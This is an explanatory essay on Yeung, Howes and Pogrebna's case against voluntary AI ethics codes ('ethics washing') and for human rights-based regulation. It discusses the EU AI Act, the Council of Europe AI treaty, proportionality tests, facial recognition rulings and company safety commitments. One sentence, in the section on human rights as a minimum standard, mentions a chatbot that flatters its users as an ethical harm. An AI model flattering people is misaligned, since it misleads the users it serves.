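# Human Rights-Centered AI Governance and Ethics Washing: The Argument of Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna

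## The chapter, the codes it answered and the law it draws on

*AI Governance by Human Rights-Centered Design, Deliberation, and Oversight* (2020), a book chapter by Karen Yeung, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna, is about who should set the standards for artificial intelligence (AI) and who should check that developers meet them. Its subtitle, *An End to Ethics Washing*, refers to the practice of signalling a commitment to ethics without holding it, or without doing enough to act on it. Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna thought the technology industry's voluntary codes of AI ethics were little more than ethics washing. They wanted the law to make developers show a public regulator that their systems comply with human rights.

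Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna posted a preprint of the chapter in June 2019 on SSRN, an online archive for law and the social sciences. Oxford University Press published the chapter in July 2020 in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. All three worked at the University of Birmingham at the time. Yeung is a legal scholar who came to AI from the study of regulation, Howes is a computer scientist who studies how people interact with machines, and Pogrebna is a behavioural data scientist with a background in economics. The chapter reflects this mix of fields, moving from constitutional theory to software testing within a few pages.

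Yeung also worked on official policy as a member of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in 2018 to advise it. She also sat on an expert committee on AI (MSI-AUT) at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU, and wrote a study for the committee on responsibility for AI within a human rights framework. The EU group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. Two months later, Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna noted in their preprint that the guidelines put human rights at their foundation but "remain entirely voluntary".

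### The backlash and the codes

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Yeung and colleagues used this as their first example. They wrote that the data let "malign actors" aim political messages at chosen groups of voters, and so interfered with the right to free and fair elections. Their other examples, which were less famous but probably affect more people, were algorithms that inform custody decisions in criminal cases and algorithms that help decide who gets housing, social security, credit or a job. They used "AI" broadly, to mean any data-driven system that classifies people or things, makes decisions or controls complex systems, together with the people and institutions around it. Scale was part of their concern, since one such system can affect thousands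 or millions of people at once.

Hostility to the large technology firms predated the Cambridge Analytica scandal. *The Economist* was writing of a "techlash" in January 2018, two months before the story broke. The firms responded by publishing principles. Google issued a set in June 2018, and industry consortia and professional bodies issued their own. Governments and public bodies did the same. The Beijing AI Principles appeared in May 2019, as did five principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In September 2019 the ethicists Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena published a survey that counted 84 such documents worldwide. Transparency was the most common value, appearing in 73 of them, and no value appeared in all. Yeung and colleagues, writing a little earlier and without a count, identified transparency, fairness and explainability as recurring values. Su (2022),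 in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, described a "proliferation" that also included engineering ethics and international regulatory frameworks.

Few of these documents had legal force. According to Yeung and colleagues, the industry met proposals for binding rules with the protest that regulation stifles innovation, though they noted that Microsoft had asked states to regulate facial recognition and that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had accepted the need for some kind of regulation of how social media content is distributed. Campaign groups had proposed human rights as the standard before Yeung and colleagues did, in the Toronto Declaration of 2018, which dealt with equality and discrimination in machine learning. Some years later the idea was still not central to the debate, and Chatham House, a London policy institute, wrote that discussions of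 AI governance had "wrongly overlooked" human rights.

### Human rights law in outline

Human rights are moral entitlements that every person has as a human being. Human rights law consists of the entitlements that states have written down and agreed to honour. The best-known list is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948 in reaction to the atrocities of the Second World War. The Declaration is not a treaty, and nobody can sue on it directly. Two UN covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights, turned most of its contents into obligations for the states that ratify them.

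Europe has two further lists of rights, from two different organisations. The Council of Europe drew up the European Convention on Human Rights (1950), which bound 47 countries when the preprint appeared and binds 46 now that Russia has left. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has, since 2009, bound EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. EU lawyers say "fundamental rights" where others say "human rights". Yeung and colleagues take most of their legal illustrations from the Convention.

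The duties in all these instruments fall on states. A person wronged by a company's algorithm cannot take the company to the human rights court in Strasbourg, but she can complain that the state failed to protect her. The Convention obliges states to protect people from some harms by private parties, as well as to refrain from harm themselves. States usually meet this duty to protect through ordinary laws that bind companies, such as those on discrimination or data protection. A regime for AI developers would also have to bind them through a statute.

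People must exhaust their options in national courts before applying to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose judgments bind the state concerned. The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets the Charter, often in reply to questions from national judges. UN committees also hear individual complaints, but only against states that have accepted the procedure, and their findings carry less legal force than a court judgment. Protection is therefore uneven, and the United States, where many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters, has not accepted the jurisdiction of any regional human rights court.

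Some rights are absolute. The Convention's ban on torture, for example, allows no exceptions. Others, like the right to liberty, have specific listed exceptions, such as imprisonment after conviction. The third group, qualified rights, matters most for AI. A state may lawfully restrict these rights for listed purposes. The preprint's example is freedom of expression, in Article 10 of the Convention, which the state may limit to prevent crime, for instance, or to protect the reputation or rights of others. But the restriction must have a basis in law and be "necessary in a democratic society", which courts decide using a structured proportionality test.

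A recent AI law applies this reasoning on a small scale. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The legislators accepted that the ban interferes with two Charter rights, freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but considered the interference justified for three reasons. The ban protects the rights of others, including dignity and private life. It excludes unrealistic depictions and images to which the person has consented. It also requires only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards from providers whose systems have some other purpose. Because the legislators set out each step, critics can identify which one they dispute.

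### Three ways to regulate

Writing down rights does not settle how to make a company respect them. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Under self-regulation, the company or its trade association writes a fairness rule that has no legal force and judges whether the company has followed it. Under conventional regulation, the law sets the requirements, such as a specific annual test for bias, and a public authority checks compliance and punishes violations.

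Under meta-regulation, the law sets a goal, such as preventing software from discriminating unlawfully, and lets the company decide how to meet it. The company must then prove to a regulator that its methods work. This leaves the technical thinking to the people who know the software best, while somebody else judges whether the result is good enough. Yeung and colleagues, who favour this approach, note that it is also called "enforced self-regulation". That name is unfortunate, because the company neither sets the goal nor decides whether it has been met. They take their definition from an article by the regulation scholar Julia Black on how such techniques fared in the financial crisis. Its title begins "Paradoxes and Failures", so the approach had known problems before it was applied to AI.

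Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna aim to show that international human rights norms, the entitlements in instruments such as the Declaration and the Convention, are the most promising standards for AI. They also sketch a regime, "human rights-centred design, deliberation and oversight", that would secure compliance with those norms. The chapter first covers the weaknesses of the codes and the case for human rights, then the regime and its four principles, the software engineering research it would need, and finally its limits and the obstacles to it.

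### The law in December 2026

The EU had no general statute on AI when the preprint appeared. It now has the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. The Act bans a small number of practices and places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, those likely to interfere seriously with safety or rights. These fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

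Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. Under Article 27, certain users, mainly public bodies and firms providing public services, must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. These duties are the part of the Act that most resembles what Yeung and colleagues proposed, but they do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation that also banned the sexual images, came into force and postponed them.

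| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First set of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

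The European Union justified the delay by saying that both the technical standards on how to comply and the national authorities that would supervise providers were late. Both reasons are credible, and the second directly matters to any regime that depends on a competent regulator.

The new dates matter more than they seem to because a high-risk system that reaches the market before its date falls under the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly. Once one unit has been lawfully sold, the provider may go on selling others of the same type and model on the same basis. A bank could buy a credit-scoring tool in November 2027 and, if nobody significantly redesigns it, use it for years outside the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. The Act's prohibitions and the EU's separate laws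 on data protection and discrimination still apply.

The other new instrument is a treaty, usually called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Preparatory work began in 2019, the year of the preprint. The treaty would oblige its parties to assess the risks that AI poses to human rights, provide remedies for violations, and set up independent oversight with adequate powers and expertise. It excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect national security. Parties must apply it to their public authorities and to companies acting on the authorities' behalf. For other companies, they must either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures".

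This treaty is not in force, although some websites describe it as such. Five signatories must ratify it first, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) had announced on 15 May. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. No EU country has signed in its own name, so on the present list the three would have to come from the fifteen other European signatories, which include the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The treaty enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more signatories had ratified it on 24 October 2026, it could not have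 entered into force before 1 February 2027.

The treaty's effect on companies will differ from place to place. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to private actors. The EU has declared that it will do so through the AI Act, so the treaty's requirements for companies that build or use high-risk systems in the EU will depend largely on duties that start in December 2027 at the earliest.

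## Ethics washing and the case against voluntary codes

Until the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, much of what a company does about the ethics of its AI depends on its own promises. Yeung and colleagues dismissed such promises as "ethics washing" when the term was about a year old. They took it from *Ethics as an escape from regulation* by Wagner (2018), who credited a talk that the internet lawyer Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", the practice of looking greener than one is. By March 2026 the philosopher Edward Harcourt could assume that most people knew of ethics washing. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, he described it as answering a worry about AI with a "meaningless kitemark" (a kitemark is a British seal of product quality).

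Wagner complained that companies and governments treated ethics as an easy substitute for regulation. He described a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. He also criticized the European Commission, which planned to base voluntary ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and asked why it did not simply call for technology to respect the Charter. The Commission had threatened stricter rules without specifying what would trigger them, so companies would probably have to violate the Charter's rights often and publicly before the Commission made those rights enforceable.

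Yeung and colleagues also cited Paul Nemitz and Hagendorff (2019). Nemitz, a senior official in the Commission's justice department, had called the industry's ethics initiatives a "genius move" because they drew attention and money towards ethics and so delayed work on the law. He remains critical in a new book that he co-wrote, the subject of Tech Policy Press' *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship*, which blames three decades of under-regulation for today's concentrations of wealth and power. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff compared 21 guidelines, asked whether such documents affect decisions in AI development, and answered "No, most often not". He argued that ethics has only weak sanctions, such as loss of reputation, and that company codes suggest to legislators that they need not act.

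Wagner charges that ethics has displaced enforceable rights, Nemitz that companies are stalling, and Hagendorff mainly that the codes do not work. Yeung and colleagues combine these charges in one paragraph, but evidence for one may not support the others.

### Insincerity, failure and convenience

The plainest case of ethics washing is a company that sells software for ranking job applicants and promises fairness without ever meaning to test for it. Another company may mean what it says but give the testing to two people, who can check only a tenth of its products. If it describes the whole range as fair in its brochures, it is also engaged in ethics washing, because it does too little to match its words. If it admits there that most of the products are unchecked, its self-regulation is still ineffective, but it misleads nobody.

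Outsiders can rarely tell what a company intends, so in 2025 Justin Biddle, John Nelson and Olajide Olugbade, who study technology policy at Georgia Tech, defined ethics washing by behaviour alone. The choice is sensible, but it means that a finding of ethics washing in their sense is not evidence of motive.

"Ethics shopping" is a different fault, which *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (Floridi, 2019) defines as choosing or mixing principles to justify what one already does. The EU's advisory group on the ethics of science and technology had warned of it in 2018. A firm whose hiring software is accurate but impossible to explain might publish principles that stress accuracy and omit explanation, all of which it could keep. Floridi separately defined "ethics lobbying" as using ethics to delay, weaken or avoid good legislation, which is close to what Nemitz alleged.

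Criticism of ethics washing can also go too far. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, observed that condemnation of the companies had turned into contempt for ethics itself. "Ethics bashing" treats moral philosophy as a public relations device, a rival to politics and organising, or ivory-tower talk. Bietti sees moral philosophy as a way of inquiring into which policies are better, which can be used to question self-regulation as well as to defend it. Yeung and colleagues mostly avoid ethics bashing, since they want "genuinely ethical AI" and object to companies deciding what that means. But they quote with approval Hagendorff's remark that ethics in general "lacks mechanisms to reinforce its own normative claims". Bietti could fairly reply that ethics was never meant to enforce its claims. Wagner also wanted to keep ethics. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee,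 reproduced on openparliament.ca, he asked that those who choose ethical frameworks make them rigorous.

### The argument and its premises

The case that Yeung and colleagues make against the codes has six premises:

1. Companies pick their own ethical standards, so the industry has no agreed set.
2. The codes do not rest on any view of the political community they are supposed to protect.
3. They offer no guidance for cases in which two values conflict.
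4. The people whom AI systems affect have no say in the standards or their use.
5. Nobody independent checks compliance, punishes violations or compensates victims.
6. Competition rewards companies that break their codes.

Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna conclude that the codes amount to "little more than a marketing exercise" meant to hold off regulation. Better drafting could fix the faults in premises 1 to 3, which concern what the codes contain, but not the others. For example, the European Commission's expert group based its guidelines on fundamental rights, but no company had to obey them.

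Companies wrote their own standards, but these differed less than one might expect. Floridi reported that much of the variety was in wording, not content, and Hagendorff found accountability, privacy and fairness in nearly 80% of the guidelines he reviewed. However, a bank and an applicant it has rejected can both favour fairness and still disagree about whether the bank's credit model is fair. Floridi accepted that loose wording lets companies interpret the principles as they like, so vagueness is probably a bigger problem than differences between the standards.

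The premise about political community is weaker. Yeung and colleagues wrote that most codes contain principles "plucked out of the air", but their example was the Beijing AI Principles, which a Chinese ministry backs and which are hardly typical of industry. Hagendorff's survey supports them better, since only one of its 21 documents, the Montréal Declaration, discussed democratic control of AI. Even so, the premise bears much more on whether the codes deserve authority than on whether companies will follow them, since a company can keep a promise not to sell weapons without having a theory of the state.

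The codes give little help when values conflict. By Hagendorff's count, Microsoft's principles were 75 words long and Google's 882, which leaves little room to explain what a hospital should do when it needs data on patients' ethnicity to test a diagnostic system for racial bias, but patients would rather keep that data private. The expert group told developers in its guidelines to reason about such trade-offs and document them, but did not explain how. Human rights law has a structured method for resolving these conflicts.

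On enforcement, Hagendorff relied on an experiment that Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill published in 2018. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work, on matters such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. Only some participants saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers to any dilemma, among either students or professionals. This is good evidence that showing people a code achieves little, but it may not apply to a company that trains its staff in the code and disciplines those who ignore it, because participants faced no penalty for ignoring the code.

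### Competition and motive

The premise about competition matters most because it explains why even a sincere company might break its code. Yeung and colleagues pointed out that the first firm into a digital market can gain a lasting advantage, since services such as Google Maps improve as more people use them. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) treats adherence to AI ethics guidelines as a social dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each does better by defecting.

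In an example with invented figures, two firms have each promised to run an ethical check that delays a product. If both run it, each earns 3. If only one skips it, that firm reaches the market first and earns 5, while the other earns 1. If both skip it, each earns 2. Each firm earns more by skipping whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 2 against 1), so both skip and end up worse off than if both had kept their promises. A fine of 3 for skipping reverses the incentive if somebody detects every breach. A firm that skips then earns 2 if the other runs the check and −1 if the other skips, while a firm that runs it earns 3 or 1.

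A damaged reputation can affect a company much as a fine does. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US military programme, after its employees protested. Hagendorff cited this as a departure from purely economic behaviour, but added that fear of reputational damage is itself an economic motive. Whatever Google's motive, the pressure worked because people outside senior management knew about the project and cared, whereas many AI systems attract no such attention.

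Yeung and colleagues also claimed "overwhelming evidence" that the industry does not honour its voluntary commitments. Their footnote cites only a 2019 report on disinformation by a committee of the UK House of Commons, for its account of broken promises by one company, Facebook. According to Hagendorff, Facebook had not published systematic AI guidelines at the time, so the committee could not have found it breaking any. The evidence in 2019 was thin, which is unsurprising because many of the codes were only a year or two old.

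The failure of voluntary codes would not prove that companies adopted them to hold off regulation. Lobbying is better evidence of motive. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, an article from 2021, describes how Amazon tried to ease the restrictions in a Washington State bill on facial recognition, and how Microsoft tried to keep a ban from being considered. But Microsoft had also asked for a law that would require documentation, independent testing and human review of important decisions. It seems to have wanted a law it could accept rather than no law at all.

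The case for binding rules is stronger without the accusation that companies act in bad faith. If competition pushes sincere companies to break their codes, a law helps those companies by binding their rivals too.

### The nuclear exception

Yeung and colleagues grant that self-regulation has worked in a few industries, such as American nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators of nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect its members' plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote about this in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The operators were a "community of shared fate", because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. Since a rival's accident could hurt an operator nearly as much as its own, each had a reason to make the others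 run their plants safely.

Two other conditions helped INPO. Most American utilities at the time were local monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers to each other. A federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, could also shut plants down, so INPO could supplement public regulation rather than replace it.

The leading AI developers meet these conditions only in part. A catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring strict rules down on all of them, and they have a common body, the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes technical reports on safety practices. But they compete directly for customers, partly by keeping their methods secret. Shared fate also depends on the kind of harm. A person whom an algorithm wrongly refuses a loan may never learn why, and her case will not threaten any other lender. Shared fate might one day discipline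 developers over catastrophic risks, but it is unlikely to do much about housing, credit or custody decisions, which were among the first harms that Yeung and colleagues listed.

### Ethics offices

Many companies have appointed people to turn their principles into practice. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade draw on a 1971 theory of how organisations work to test whether such an ethics office has any power. The office must cope with uncertainty that matters to other departments, for example by deciding whether a product with unclear social effects may go on sale. It must be hard to replace. It must also be central, meaning that its work connects with that of other departments and the company's main business would quickly suffer if it stopped. An office that fails even one of these conditions is merely symbolic, however able its staff.

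Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019 to help apply its AI principles, and dissolved it nine days later after objections to its membership. The members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year and given advice that product teams could ignore. Biddle and his co-authors argue that losing the council would not have significantly disrupted the company even if it had operated for longer.

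An investigator applying the test elsewhere would ask whether any project needs the office's approval, whether the office has ever refused it, and whether other departments obeyed. In their view, a company that advertises its ethics is obliged to answer. If it doesn't, that is a reason to suspect ethics washing, though not proof. The method's weak point is that an outsider without legal powers depends on the candour of the company under suspicion. An office with enough power to pass the test may also have too few staff, waive its reviews when a deadline is close, or help conceal misconduct.

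Their account of what gives an ethics office power is more useful to Yeung and colleagues than the test. A company finds it hard to ignore its ethics office when customers or campaigners press for the office, when the state requires the work it does, or when employees the company needs to keep insist on it. A legal duty is probably the most durable of these sources of power, because public attention fades and employees leave.

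### How companies have kept their promises

The evidence on voluntary commitments is better now than in 2019. In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight commitments from 15 AI companies, such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 indicators and looked for proof in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently gave each company one point or none on each indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

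The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the individual company scores they describe are consistent with 17%.

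The researchers counted only public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any, so these figures do not mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. A company might protect its weights well and, for good reasons, not explain how. Some scores were also generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also do not show what companies would have done without signing. The firmest finding is that the scheme gave nobody the task of monitoring the companies or telling the public what they had done. This gives the premise about enforcement more support than a report on Facebook alone.

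Another weakness of voluntary codes is that companies can withdraw their commitments, as Google did with part of its AI principles. It published the principles in June 2018, shortly after telling staff that it would not renew its Maven contract. They listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post at the time, senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. The revised principles still mention human rights and international law but no longer include a specific pledge on weapons.

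It would be unfair to call the whole episode ethics washing, because the pledge may well have restrained Google for nearly seven years, and removing it openly was more honest than breaking it in secret. But Google could withdraw the pledge by editing a web page, and it cited competition when it did so, much as Yeung and colleagues would have predicted.

OpenAI made a newer promise of this kind in 2026. Its staff had banned a user's account without telling the police, months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Under pressure from the Canadian government, the company pledged to change when it reports users. In an interview for CIVICUS LENS's *AI Governance* (2026), the researcher Caio Machado pointed out that OpenAI could change its threshold again, and that the pledge gave no independent body the power to review the company's decisions. The pledge also did not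 bind OpenAI's competitors.

### Outside review by consent

The latest American commitments do provide for outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord had no deadlines until a meeting on 3 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must now form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor by 31 December, but faces no penalty for missing the date.

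This is an advance on the 2023 commitments because the six companies have accepted a common set of duties and an outsider will examine each company. Wagner's criteria for a serious ethical framework include independent external oversight, which he said need not be public, so a sufficiently independent auditor could meet that criterion. Yeung and colleagues, however, ask for a public regulator that can investigate and punish. Under the accord, the companies hire the auditors who will judge them, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Oddly, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies' dates for control standards fall in January, after the deadline for hiring the people who would presumably apply them.

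METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed Anthropic in November 2026. The review helps show what a capable outsider can do when a company consents. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on how quickly its models were improving, and METR published its own estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it thought publication could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason. Because METR had seen the evidence, it could still tell readers that the missing material was important. But Anthropic decided what the public could read, and METR had no power to order changes in response to its findings.

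The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Legal force would address the missing penalties, but it would not by itself extend the accord beyond the safety of advanced models or beyond six companies. A firm that sells hiring or credit-scoring software could still choose its own ethical standards, subject to any other laws that apply, and the accord would not require an audit.

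## Human rights as the standard for AI systems

Yeung and colleagues think human rights norms are the best source of ethical standards for companies that may not choose their own, for four reasons. Governments around the world recognise these norms, which rest on the equal dignity of every person. The norms are part of the constitutional order of democracies. They include a structured way to resolve conflicts between values, and courts and other bodies interpret and enforce them.

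Yeung and colleagues wanted human rights norms to set a minimum standard that conduct must meet to count as ethical. They wrote that these norms can meet "many (albeit not all)" of the concerns that people discuss as AI ethics. Software that makes a factory farm more efficient at the animals' expense, or a chatbot that flatters its users, may not violate any human right. Chatham House also sees a role for both ethics and human rights, arguing that neither can replace the other and that ethics can precede and supplement regulation.

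In *Beyond a Human Rights–Based Approach to AI Governance*, Nathalie Smuha (2020) examined and rejected the charges that human rights are too Western, too individualistic, too narrow and too abstract. The charge of narrowness is much weaker if human rights are only a minimum standard, but it would be strong again if a regulator treated compliance with them as proof that a system was ethical.

### International recognition

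The lists of rights in the Americas, Africa and Europe differ, but Yeung and colleagues trace them all to a commitment to equal dignity. Chatham House adds the practical argument that states needed worldwide consultation, negotiation and compromise to agree on the Universal Declaration and the two UN covenants, and that there is no evidence they would find it easier to agree on AI ethics from scratch.

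The charge that human rights are too Western has some basis in history. When the General Assembly adopted the Declaration in 1948, most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote. But Peng-chun Chang of China, Charles Malik of Lebanon and Hansa Mehta of India helped draft it. Decolonisation had doubled the UN's membership by 1966, when the Assembly adopted both covenants without a dissenting vote.

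A more serious weakness is that neither of the two countries with the leading AI companies has ratified both of the main human rights covenants. The United States has never ratified the covenant that contains the right to social security, and China has never ratified the one that contains freedom of expression. Yeung and colleagues admit that legal recognition of rights varies with political ideology. One benefit Su sees in human rights law is that a shared standard could discourage companies from moving to the country with the laxest rules, but it can do so only where governments enforce it to a similar degree.

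### The constitution of a democracy

Yeung and colleagues argue that because AI systems increasingly shape people's opportunities, a democracy must protect human rights in these systems to remain a place where people are free to live as they choose. This is a good argument to make to a European parliament, which human rights law already binds. But it gives an authoritarian government no reason to agree, so it fits poorly with the claim that human rights norms are universal.

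The philosopher van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, described the approach of Yeung and colleagues as "playing safe and falling back to a human rights regime". He made the remark in passing, but the rest of his essay suggests what he meant. He thinks ethicists have relied too much on lists of principles, which companies can easily abuse, and too little on close study of the politics of technology. One of his examples is a 1970s American commission on medical research, whose members usually agreed on what to do in a particular case but disagreed about the moral reasoning behind it.

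Human rights law is less open to this criticism than a company's code, because judges develop it case by case, comparing new facts with those of earlier cases. Van Maanen's point about politics is harder to answer. A judge may decide whether a city's welfare software violated one claimant's rights, but will seldom ask why the city bought it or why so few companies could supply it. A legislator about to bind thousands of companies has good reason to play safe and prefer norms that lawyers already know how to apply.

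### The proportionality test

Yeung and colleagues use Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression, to show how human rights lawyers resolve conflicts between values, such as one between free expression and free elections. The codes left these conflicts unresolved.

Suppose that a state forbids social media companies to target political adverts at people by means of personality profiles inferred from their data, and that a company challenges the ban. A court would take the following steps:

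1. **Interference.** The court asks whether the ban restricts the right at all. It does, since Article 10 protects the freedom to impart information, including in adverts.
2. **Legality.** The restriction must be "prescribed by law". The law must be public, clear enough for people to foresee how it applies, and strict enough to prevent officials from using it arbitrarily. A minister's private request to the company would fail here.
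3. **Legitimate aim.** The state must be pursuing one of the purposes listed in Article 10(2). Protecting voters' privacy and free elections falls under "the rights of others". Sparing the government embarrassment is not on the list.
4. **Suitability and necessity.** The ban must help to achieve its aim, and no milder measure may do the job as well. The company might argue that labels on the adverts would be enough.
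5. **Balance.** The benefit to voters must justify the loss of expression.

Chatham House describes a similar sequence at the UN Human Rights Committee, which asks whether a state has interfered with the right of peaceful assembly, then whether the interference was lawful, and then whether it was necessary and proportionate. The order is useful because a restriction can fail at an early step, before anyone has to decide whether elections matter more than speech.

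Smuha's fourth charge, that human rights are too abstract, applies mainly to the last two steps. Yeung and colleagues would reply that past judgments provide the detail, and Su likewise thinks that human rights law can help to define contested terms such as fairness and equality. But courts sometimes reach different results in similar cases. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated Article 10 by using its ban on political advertising to keep an animal welfare group's advert off television. In 2013, in *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom*, the court upheld a similar British ban by nine votes to eight. A software engineer could learn from both judgments which considerations matter, but would struggle to predict how the court would decide the next case.

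### Live facial recognition

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras scanned the faces of passers-by, and software compared each face with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If the software found no match, it deleted the person's biometric data almost immediately. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition three months later. He argued that the police had violated his right to private life under Article 8 of the Convention. This is a qualified right with much the same structure as Article 10.

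The High Court dismissed his claim in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal found for him on three of his five grounds. His Article 8 claim succeeded at the legality step because the judges found that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One category on the watchlists was simply people who might be of interest for intelligence purposes.

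Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges thought the potential benefits were great and the effect on him negligible. His lawyers asked them to count the effect on everyone else the cameras had scanned, perhaps 500,000 people in 2017 and 2018. The judges replied that a negligible effect does not carry more weight because many people experience it. This reasoning is a problem for Yeung and colleagues, who worry about AI partly because one system can affect so many people at once. It also supports the charge that human rights are too individualistic more strongly than any general argument about Western values does. Human rights law protects some collective activities, such as assembly and association, but a court that reasons this way can miss a harm that is small for each person and large for a society.

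The other two successful grounds concerned duties in British statutes. The force's data protection assessment was deficient because the force had wrongly assumed that its use of the cameras complied with Article 8. Its equality duty also required it to check properly whether the software was biased by race or sex, which it had never done. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons.

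A designer could draw several lessons from the judgment. The software should delete the data of people who do not match and let a police force restrict watchlists and locations in line with published rules. The supplier should give buyers enough information to test for bias. But the judges set no acceptable error rate or maximum watchlist size, and the designer could not have fixed the most important defect, the lack of clear rules for officers.

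Later cases have dealt with both legality and necessity. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of a man who had staged a peaceful one-person protest on the Moscow metro. The police identified him from images on social media, then used live facial recognition to find and arrest him. The court doubted that Russian law was clear enough but decided the case on necessity, holding that the technology was far too intrusive a response to a peaceful protest. In Britain, the Metropolitan Police's cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson in 2024. He and the campaigner Silkie Carlo challenged the force's policy in the High Court, partly because they thought it still gave officers too much freedom over where to use the cameras.

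These rulings fit Chatham House's view that whether facial recognition complies with human rights law depends on how the police configure and constrain it. Legislators can be more precise than judges. The EU's AI Act prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in certain serious crimes. Even then, the police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Smuha wants legislators to adopt rules that make human rights more concrete where necessary.

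### Enforcement, and what the UN has added

Bridges could not have brought the same claim against the company that made the software, because human rights treaties mainly bind states. Chatham House responds to this objection by citing the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. Under these principles, governments must take reasonable steps to ensure that companies respect human rights, and companies have a responsibility to do so wherever they operate.

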